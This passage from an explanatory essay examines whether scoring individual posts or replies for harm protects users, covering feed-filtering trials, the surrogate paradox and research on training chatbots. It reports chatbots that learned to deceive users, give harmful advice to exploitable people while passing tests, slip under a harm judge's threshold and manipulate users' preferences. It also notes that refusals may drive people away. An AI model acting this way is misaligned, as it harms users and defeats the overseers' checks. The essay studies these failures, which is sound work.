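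If this explanation is right, the problem is what the score measures, not the practice of scoring posts individually. A better score could take into account who wrote the post. But the explanation is much less certain than the main result. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after seeing that symptoms had risen in the first group of participants. The estimate of 0.34 comes from 171 people, and it falls to 0.21 when they include later answers from the first group. They also did not randomise who had a feed full of friends' posts.

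There are good reasons to take the rise in symptoms seriously. The researchers registered the comparison in advance, and the analysis they originally planned produces a similar result. Symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher after twelve weeks, though that estimate is less precise. People in the treated group were no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed.

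I would still expect the true effect to be smaller than 0.15.

A trial of this size can reach significance only with an estimate of about 0.10 or more, so significant results from such trials tend to overstate the effect. The researchers planned for about 2,578 participants but enrolled 1,394, and analyzed fewer than half of those, though dropout was unrelated to treatment.

There is also some tension with Stray's trial. For the ranking that lowered toxic posts, the estimated effect on well-being was 0.003 standard deviations (−0.050 to 0.056), an interval that excludes a decline of 0.15. Both results could be correct, because that ranking moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them and raised constructive posts at the same time. The trial also measured well-being by how often people felt cheerful, calm and rested, not by whether they had symptoms of anxiety or depression.

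A company might have good reason to hide toxic posts even if doing so makes readers worse off. The trial measured effects only on the people whose feeds it filtered, not on the people whom toxic posts attack, and it did not measure any violence they encourage. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning on toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look.

### Labels for mood

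Kelly and Sharot tested something similar with web searches. They studied how negative the pages people read are, which software can score from the text alone. According to MIT News, they gave people three search results for each of several queries and showed some participants where each result fell on a scale from "feel better" to "feel worse". People who saw these labels chose fewer negative pages and more positive ones. In a follow-up study, people who viewed more positive content reported a significantly better mood.

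Here the score, which describes a page's emotional tone, is nearly the same thing as the outcome, the reader's emotional state. But the result concerns mood, and changes in mood faded quickly among Piccardi's volunteers. Someone who avoids every page marked "feel worse" may also miss information they need, such as the symptoms of an illness.

### Giving up the whole app

Removing high-scoring posts can prevent only part of whatever harm a feed does, so it is useful to know how people fare when they give up the feed entirely. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in two large randomised trials before the 2020 election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who deactivated Instagram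 improved by 0.041. The comparison groups had also deactivated for the first week, so these figures measure the effect of five more weeks away.

The Facebook effect seemed to come from users over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that Reuters described in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). American school districts suing Meta allege in the filings that the company shut the research down because of its findings. Meta says it stopped the study because of flaws in the method, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That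 Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*. The press reports give no sample size or effect size, so the study adds little to Allcott's beyond the direction of the effect.

People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and may say they feel better because they expect to. Most of Piccardi's volunteers had no such cue. Quitting also changes much more than the posts people see, because it frees up time and cuts off contact with friends.

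The deactivation results make the toxicity result more puzzling. If giving up Facebook improves mental health by 0.06 standard deviations, but losing the toxic posts alone worsens it by 0.15, then giving up everything else on Facebook would have to improve it by about 0.21. This assumes that the effects add up and that the two groups are comparable, and both assumptions may be false. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that other parts of the feed, such as posts that invite unflattering comparisons, could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the toxic posts. That is possible, but the size of that implied effect is another reason to suspect that 0.15 is too high.

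### Small effects and undetectable ones

| Trial | Change to the feed | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts for a week | Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer hostile posts for a week | Anger while scrolling | −5.05 points (−7.68 to −2.42) |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings for three to four months | Hostility between parties | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |
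| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings for three to four months | Well-being | −0.003 SD (−0.040 to 0.034) |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic share cut from 7.75% to 0.05% for six weeks | Anxiety and depression symptoms | +0.15 SD (0.05 to 0.25) |

The fall in hostility in Stray's trial is a small effect that the researchers detected. The result for well-being is different, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With a standard error of 0.019, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true size was at least

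$$2.8\times 0.019\approx 0.053$$

standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the benefit of giving up Facebook for five more weeks. The extension altered only the feeds people saw in a desktop browser, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. If better rankings of those feeds did a quarter as much good as quitting Facebook, the trial would have had about a 12% chance of noticing. A trial with an 80% chance would need well over 100,000 people.

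The interval does rule out large average effects, good or bad, of rankings like these on users' well-being.

The trials suggest that an item score works best when it measures something close to the outcome. Using a score for partisan hostility changed people's feelings about the other party, and people chose different pages to read when they were told how negative the pages were. The toxicity trials offer the most useful comparison because they used similar scores for two different outcomes. Hiding toxic posts made people's own writing less toxic, but their mental health, which is further removed from what the score measures, got worse.

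This reading is plausible, but a handful of trials can't establish it. They differ in platform, year, length and participants, and it is easy to decide which outcomes are "close" to a score once you know the results. Anger seems close to toxicity, but hiding toxic posts had no clear effect on anger. Few people answered that question, however. The evidence that scores work best over short periods is even weaker. The effects on anger and sadness faded in Piccardi's trial, but Stray and colleagues found less hostility after months.

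A better test would randomly assign people to feeds that use several different scores and measure the same outcomes for everyone after a day, a month and six months. It would also need to include the feeds people see on their phones, so in practice a platform would have to run the test or give researchers access.

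## When does optimising an item score make the person worse off?

The trial that hid toxic posts removed nearly all of them, but people's symptoms of anxiety and depression rose. Doctors had seen the same problem decades earlier with drugs that improved heart patients' test results but made the patients more likely to die.

### Drugs that calmed the heartbeat

Some people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which are associated with a higher risk of dying. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this prevented sudden deaths. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then assigned the patient at random to the drug or a placebo, so by that measure the treatment worked for everyone in the trial.

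After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

The extra beats were a surrogate, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to explain the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Criteria for surrogate end points*, this can happen even if a better surrogate causes a better outcome.

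An item harm score is also a surrogate, with the filter as the treatment. The filter may have a side effect that the score doesn't measure, such as cutting someone off from relatives who swear a lot. If the posts weren't causing the harm, filtering them lowers the score without any benefit to offset that side effect.

The paradox can also arise because the filter affects people differently. Suppose it lowers the total score of 90 users by 1 point each, but the posts it removes were doing them no harm. For 10 other users, the replacement posts raise the total by 2 points each, and each added point causes one unit of harm. Across all 100 users, the average score falls by 0.7 while the average harm rises by 0.2.

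The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) writes the second requirement as

$$Y\perp T\mid S,$$

where $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome. Once you know $S$, knowing $T$ tells you nothing more about $Y$. The heart drugs can't have met this requirement. If the extra beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, and fewer beats meant fewer deaths, then patients on the drugs would have died less often.

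For a feed, Prentice's criterion requires that people with the same total item score fare equally well with and without the filter. This may not hold in the pair model, because a filter can change how many posts share a theme without changing the total. A company can check the criterion only by running a trial of the filter and measuring how people fare. That trial already shows whether the filter helps, so the score is useful only for judging later filters, which may have different side effects.

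*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even a surrogate that meets it can fail to show harm to individuals. If a filter makes ten people depressed and relieves depression in ten others with the same scores, the share of depressed people at each score doesn't change. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that statisticians have since found testable conditions that rule out the paradox for averages, and limits on how many people can be harmed without a good surrogate showing it.

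### How often do companies see reversals?

Companies have a lot of experience using short-term measures in place of long-term ones, and they say that reversals are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom said that the early and late effects of a change usually point in the same direction. Netflix reviewed 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

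But the participants listed changes to content quality among the exceptions. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users. A month later those users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but two years later they were less active. A company that trusted the first month's figures would have dropped its rules against clickbait.

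In both cases the filter helped, judged by how much people used the product, and early engagement was the misleading surrogate. None of these figures shows whether users were better off. They also offer limited reassurance about harm scores, because Netflix was mostly comparing early and late versions of the same measure. This month's viewing is much more closely related to next month's viewing than a post's toxicity is to its reader's depression.

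### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

A score that measures one thing perfectly can still do damage because of what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point you can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer gives the system a proxy that counts fewer than $L$ of the attributes, and the system maximises that proxy.

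One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue $A$, quality of engagement $B$, variety $C$ and community well-being $D$. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only $A+B$. Users' limited attention imposes the constraint

$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100.$$

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with plenty of variety and well-being but little revenue or engagement.

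| | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises the proxy throughout, but the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Anyone who checked only the first half of the process would conclude that the proxy was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly to gain more of something the proxy includes. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first, called compactness, is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either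 impossible or bad. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result depends on that last condition. If the recommender had started out badly designed, with all four attributes at 3, the true value would have risen from 12 to 14.1. The floor at zero would have limited the damage. The philosopher Neth makes this objection with a similar example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He also points out that compactness excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail there too.

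Neth suggests a different condition. If the proxy omits an attribute that is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today, then fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The balanced feed in the middle row meets this condition, because no feed with zero variety is worth more than 17.3, which is less than the balanced feed is worth.

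All of these results describe the end of the process, not how soon the decline begins. A company that deletes the worst 1% of posts is far from that end, so the theorem gives it little reason to worry. The model better fits a chatbot trained for thousands of steps to maximise a score.

### Several mild videos for one bad one

When a company bars an item, something else takes its place. Suppose someone's feed has one long video about hopelessness that scores 0.5 and four short ones on the same theme that score 0.04 each. The scores add up to 0.66. The pair model adds 0.02 of harm for each pair of videos on the same theme, so the ten pairs bring the harm to 0.86.

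A filter with a threshold of 0.3 now removes the long video. The ranker maximises engagement based on what this person watches, so it fills the time with five more short videos about hopelessness. The nine short videos have a total score of only 0.36, but they make 36 pairs, and the harm rises to 1.08.

The result depends on how many themed videos the ranker adds. If it replaced the long video with one short video, the harm would fall to 0.40. With three replacements it would be 0.70, still an improvement, and with four it would be 0.88, slightly worse than before. If all five replacements were about cooking, the harm would be 0.28. A company could therefore avoid the problem without a better harm score by checking what its ranker shows people right after the filter changes their feeds.

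These numbers are invented, and the harm is inferred from a model. The toxicity trial did measure harm to real people, but its paper attributes that harm to the loss of contact with others rather than to whatever filled the gaps. Piccardi's trial on X moved hostile posts down and other posts up, and people's feelings towards the other party improved slightly.

### Training a chatbot against a harm judge

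A feed filter acts on posts that people have already written, but training changes what the chatbot writes. The chatbot may therefore end up writing harmful replies that the judge doesn't detect.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In each round they collected conversations and trained each model towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated. Some simulated users gave good ratings to harmful replies. For example, a user tempted to take drugs gave a good rating when the model encouraged it.

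Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A chatbot acting as a life coach encouraged drug use, violence and theft when users wanted encouragement. A booking assistant told customers their tickets were confirmed even though its booking tool had failed.

The researchers then added a judge, another language model that filtered out harmful conversations before training. In one version, it rated harm from 1 to 5 and discarded any conversation scoring above 2. With the judge, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

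To see how this can happen, suppose a chatbot writes three replies:

| Reply | User's rating | Judge's harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 9 | 4.0 |
| Subtly harmful | 7 | 1.9 |
| Honest | 5 | 1.0 |

The judge removes the first reply, so training makes replies like the second more likely. After many rounds, the chatbot's replies score just under the limit. Williams and colleagues saw something like this with the life coach, which became consistently harmful even though the judge had passed every example used to train it.

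The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, although no version of the judge did best everywhere. Even the booking result may be an improvement for the customer, since it is better to be talked out of a trip than to turn up at the airport without a ticket. But customers are less likely to notice and complain.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data worked less well. It did little to reduce the life coach's harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the resulting models did better on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

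The tests also missed harm to a small group. In one experiment, only 2% of the life coach's users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and gave them bad advice, while advising everyone else properly. Its test scores were no worse than before training. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about two with such users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

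Williams and colleagues also had one of these models write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Penalising such reasoning during training might not help, because the model could learn to hide it and keep giving the same advice.

### Do real users reward harmful replies?

No real people took part in Williams's experiments, so the harm is inferred from what the chatbots wrote. The results matter in practice only if some real users reward replies that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this among Claude's users. People who have just adopted a false belief have no reason to complain about it, and conversations in which this seemed to have actually happened got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

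Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would get a heart emoji, which users add to about one in every thousand messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version got 28% more.

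Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts. The chatbot became more bubbly, and with too much of this training it began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts. The heart predictor had also learned to mark down some correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped.

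Here the item scores were useful because they showed that something was getting worse, and Han and colleagues preferred the version with the smaller weight. But the researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and they didn't measure whether the extra hearts went with better or worse lives.

Instructions to behave well may not prevent the problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. On a simulated social network, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and the models misbehaved even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

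Larger models aren't reliably safer either. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of Williams's settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. They measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to those users than to the others. In life coaching, larger models tended to have a smaller gap (the rank correlation with model size was −0.84). Larger models tended to have a larger gap when a general assistant gave advice about risky behaviour (+0.81) and when models answered political questions (+0.72).

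Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful, but a sycophancy test predicted it well in the advice setting. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so the study could have missed modest predictive value in some of the other tests. In the life-coaching results, larger models often earned high ratings with safe replies, for instance by improving their tone, so training on user ratings doesn't always push a model towards harm.

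### Recommending only harmless films

A feed could also harm people without showing them any harmful items, by changing what they want. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) imagine a recommender that filters out every harmful item, though users can still find such items elsewhere.

In their model, a list of numbers $v$ describes each item and a similar list $u$ describes the user's tastes. An item's appeal is $e^{v\cdot u}$, which grows as the item gets closer to what the user likes. The user either clicks on a recommendation or looks elsewhere and picks from everything available, in proportion to its appeal. The chance of a harmful choice is

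$$p_H=(1-p_{\text{click}})\,\frac{s_H}{s_\Omega},$$

where $s_H$ is the combined appeal of all harmful items and $s_\Omega$ that of all items.

If tastes never change, the recommender can influence only $p_{\text{click}}$. It then minimises harm by showing whatever the user is most likely to click, which also maximises clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for harm, however large, doesn't change the optimal recommendations.

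But people may develop a taste for what they watch. In simplified form, the model updates the user's tastes after each choice by

$$u_{t+1}=\beta u_0+\alpha v_t+(1-\alpha-\beta)u_t,$$

where $u_0$ is the user's original taste and $v_t$ is the item just chosen. The stationary point is where tastes stop moving. Setting $u_{t+1}=u_t=\bar u$ gives

$$\bar u=\frac{\beta u_0+\alpha\bar v}{\beta+\alpha},$$

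with $\bar v$ as the average item chosen. Since choices depend on tastes in turn, Chee and colleagues find $\bar u$ by repeating the calculation until it settles, and they prove that under certain conditions it always settles at the same point.

Suppose one number describes how violent a film is. A user's taste starts at 0, and they always click on the recommended films, which are fairly violent at 0.8 but still allowed. With Chee's values of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.15$, the user's taste settles at 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. The appeal of a banned film with a violence score of 1 rises from $e^0=1$ to $e^{0.62}\approx1.85$. If the recommender had shown comedies with a score of 0, the banned film's appeal would have stayed at 1.

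The researchers tested the idea with real film ratings from 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the IMDb parents' guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or swearing. They then simulated how tastes would change under different recommendation policies.

| Policy | Harmful choices, action | Clicks, action | Harmful choices, sci-fi | Clicks, sci-fi |
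|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for changing tastes | 5.5% | 81.0% | 3.7% | 81.2% |
| Treats tastes as fixed | 7.1% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 74.9% |
| Recommends at random | 16.2% | 48.7% | 12.9% | 38.5% |

The policy that accounted for changing tastes did better on both measures because it favoured films that users would come to like but that had little in common with the harmful ones. The policy that treated tastes as fixed led to more harmful choices than necessary, though far fewer than recommending at random. A method that alternated between updating tastes and picking the best films for them also did worse than the full solution in most genres, and Chee and colleagues prove that it can be worse by any amount in specially built cases.

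A better item score, such as one that measured how close a permitted film was to the banned ones, might prevent much of this harm. The score would have to vary by person, since the same film affects some users more than others.

The ratings came from real people, but the changes in taste and the harm were both simulated. The advantage of planning for changing tastes also shrinks as $\beta$, the pull of people's original tastes, grows. Hosseinmardi found that people's own preferences explained most of the political videos they watched on YouTube, which suggests that this pull may be strong, at least for politics.

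### Driving people elsewhere

Under Chee's formula, an over-cautious filter could also do harm even if tastes stay the same. Suppose the filter removes so many harmless posts that the chance of a click falls from 80% to 60%. People then look elsewhere 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of a harmful choice doubles. The only sign of a problem in the platform's own records would be lower engagement.

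Something similar may have happened when Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. People got around the restrictions by misspelling the tags. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), named after one of these misspellings, Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The misspellings became more elaborate over time. Posts that used them drew more engagement, and their other tags more often concerned self-harm.

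The evidence comes from real users, but the researchers measured posts and reactions, not anyone's health. The people most committed to an eating disorder may have been the most willing to learn new spellings, so their posts would have been more extreme even if the ban changed nobody. The researchers also couldn't tell from posts how many people searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up, and the ban may have worked for those people.

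A chatbot that refuses a person in distress and gives a hotline number gets the same safety score whether the person calls the number, feels dismissed and closes the app, or turns to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Moore and colleagues could count how often a chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, but they couldn't tell from chat logs whether anyone called. Both the harm and the benefit of refusals are therefore inferences from such records.

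Suppose a hotline message leads 5% of people to call and 20% to leave the conversation. The message does more good than harm only if calling helps more than four times as much as leaving hurts. Calling could easily help that much when someone is about to attempt suicide, but it could easily fall short when someone has mentioned feeling low and wants to talk. A chatbot can also give the number and carry on the conversation, which might result in almost as many calls with fewer people leaving. To find out, a company would have to vary the reply at random among people who aren't in immediate danger and ask them some weeks later how they are.

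## What could be optimised instead, and what would that risk?

A company that asks people how they are some weeks later can use the answers to choose between two hotline replies, or make them the target for its whole chatbot or feed. Several other targets lie between these answers and the item score. Targets closer to the person miss less of the harm, but they are slower, more expensive and noisier to measure, and optimising them may lead a system to change the person.

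### Counting posts on one theme

The simplest alternative is to cap the number of posts on a theme, as YouTube does with some of the videos it recommends to teenagers, and let the ranking system pick the most engaging feed within that cap. In the pair model, ten posts about hopelessness cause a total harm of 1.3. A cap of five, with neutral posts in the other five places, would reduce this to 5 × 0.04 for the posts plus 10 × 0.02 for the pairs they form, or 0.4.

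A softer version lowers a post's ranking score for each post on the same theme that the person has already seen. If the reduction is 0.02 per earlier post, the tenth post's score falls by 0.18, which is exactly the harm it adds by pairing with the other nine. A post the person would value highly can still be shown.

A cap can work without anyone proving that a particular post is harmful. But it doesn't prevent harm from one terrible post or from a mixture of themes, such as dieting videos among posts about loneliness. It also does little for someone who can be harmed by just three posts.

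Caps on distressing themes may hurt business less than companies fear. Sigerson and colleagues report that when YouTube made its homepage recommendations more varied, in an experiment lasting more than four months, the number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over time. However, the experiment measured viewing, not well-being, and it increased variety in general rather than capping distressing themes.

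### Judges that read the whole history

A company can also have a language model judge the whole conversation or viewing history. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two patterns that a judge of single replies will miss: replies that each look benign but do harm through repetition, and harmful behaviour that appears only after several turns. A judge that sees the whole conversation can in principle catch both.

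However, a judge that rereads the whole conversation after every new message will have read about 500,000 messages, counting repeats, by the time the conversation reaches 1,000. A running summary would reduce the reading, but it may leave out a crucial sentence.

A chatbot can also learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to detect, as happened in Williams's experiments. The judge, like Microsoft's detectors, can measure only risk.

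### Staged conversations

A company can test a chatbot on simulated users before releasing it. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues did this with four chatbots from 2024 in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, covering friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning. Three models then labelled every reply for humanlike behaviours, such as empathy or claims to have a body, and a behaviour counted if at least two models found it.

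Most of these behaviours first appeared in turns two to five more often than in the first reply. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of what the chatbots did. The later appearances don't show that the chatbots became more humanlike as the conversations went on. If every reply has a 10% chance of showing a particular behaviour, regardless of what came before, 41% of five-turn conversations will contain it, and in 76% of those it will first appear after the first reply.

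The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to either a highly humanlike chatbot or a minimally humanlike one, and their impressions matched the labels. This supports the labels as a measure of how humanlike people find a chatbot, but seeing a chatbot as humanlike isn't in itself a harm.

Simulated users make it possible to test how a chatbot treats a teenager in crisis without putting a real teenager at risk. But they can't show how a conversation affects someone's later life, and a five-turn simulation is very short compared with Allan Brooks's million-word conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using trials with real people to establish which behaviours affect them, then testing chatbots for those behaviours cheaply. The company would have to repeat the trials from time to time, because the effect may not increase steadily with the behaviour. In Kirk's trial, attachment peaked at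 a moderate level of friendliness.

### Asking people what went wrong

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later advised Instagram, has long argued that platforms should ask users directly about harm. He worked on an Instagram survey that asked people about recent bad experiences, such as bullying or unwanted sexual advances, and he described this work to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023.

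A survey can reveal harm that breaks no rule. A classifier may score a stranger's fifth friendly message to a 14-year-old as harmless, but in a survey she can say she didn't want it. Surveys also count people instead of views. Even if only 0.05% of views are of violating posts, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week has a 39% chance of seeing at least one, assuming those views are spread at random.

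But people can report only what they recognise as bad. Brooks might have rated his conversations excellent while he believed he had made a great discovery. People with the worst experiences may also be less likely to answer a survey. If 10% of users had a bad experience and they are half as likely to respond as everyone else, only about 5% of responses will report one.

### Rating advice once the result is known

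People often rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects a chatbot that learns from their ratings. In the main test, the chatbot advised simulated shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shoppers had to ask it about them.

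A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so a shopper who paid $500 for a television when a suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings from right after the conversation, satisfaction rose, but the shoppers' average score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

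Hindsight simulation postpones the rating. A language model plays the shopper, decides what to buy and works out the consequences, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K. Only then does it rate the advice. Since the consequences don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, a false promise no longer pays. The researchers then tried both versions of the chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
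|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings would have suggested that the two versions were about equally good.

This is strong evidence for waiting, at least where the consequences are as easy to work out as whether a television has 8K. Nobody has a comparable model of how two hundred sympathetic replies affect someone's friendships, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation.

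Their method also assumes that people's preferences stay the same. If the chatbot had convinced the shopper that resolution doesn't matter, the shopper might have been just as happy in hindsight.

### Forecasting the outcome from early signs

For outcomes that take months, a company can combine several early measurements into a forecast, which the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues call a surrogate index. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new ranking will make people lonelier. From past users, it learns how loneliness after six months, $Y$, relates to first-week behaviour, $S$, and to facts it knew beforehand, $X$, such as age:

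$$\hat Y=E[Y\mid S,X].$$

It then runs a one-week trial and compares the average loneliness forecasts under the new and old rankings. Suppose each weekly late-night session predicts 0.03 more loneliness and each message to a friend predicts 0.01 less. If the new ranking leads to two fewer late-night sessions and three fewer messages, forecast loneliness changes by −0.06 + 0.03 = −0.03, a slight improvement.

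*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such forecasts:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the trial, nothing hidden influences both which ranking people get and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements capture the ranking's whole effect on later loneliness, as Prentice's criterion requires.
- **Comparability:** early behaviour predicts later loneliness in the same way in the trial as in the past data.

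Adding more measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. But as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out, the forecast can still fail if something else influences both the early behaviour and the outcome. For example, people with close families may send more messages and also be less lonely. If a ranking pushed everyone to send more messages, the forecast would then predict less loneliness even though no one had become less lonely.

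The method can work well for business outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index using at least the first month's data were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But in a 21-month experiment on adverts at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

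Optimising the index can also stop it from working as a predictor. In the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, one participant gave the example of a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but may no longer predict anything.

Companies also tend to stop experiments that go very badly, so they have few long-term results from harmful changes to learn from. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that being able to run more experiments outweighs the loss of reliability. That may be sensible for Netflix, where a mistake means losing some subscriptions, but it is harder to defend where a mistake leaves people depressed.

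### Scoring better by lowering expectations

The main objection to outcome-level objectives is that a system rewarded for a person's later state can improve its score by changing the person, including how they answer the survey. This risk would remain even if the measurements were excellent.

Suppose a user's satisfaction depends on how good this week's posts are compared with what they have come to expect:

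$$\text{satisfaction}=5+\text{quality}-\text{expectation}.$$

Their expectation starts at 8 and each week moves halfway towards the quality they have just seen. A steady feed shows posts of quality 8 throughout, while a rigged feed shows posts of quality 4 for three weeks and then switches to 8.

| Week | Satisfaction, steady feed | Quality, rigged feed | Expectation, rigged feed | Satisfaction, rigged feed |
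|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

If the company surveys users only in week 4, the rigged feed scores higher, 8.5 to 5, even though the user had three bad weeks. Nobody has to design the recommender to do this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

Weekly surveys would solve the problem here, because the answers add up to 16.5 for the rigged feed and 20 for the steady feed. They wouldn't help if the system could lower users' expectations without showing bad posts. For example, a chatbot that persuaded a lonely user that hardly anyone has close friends might raise all of that user's later survey answers.

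Optimising for people's satisfaction can harm them even when they answer honestly about how satisfied they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but truly content.

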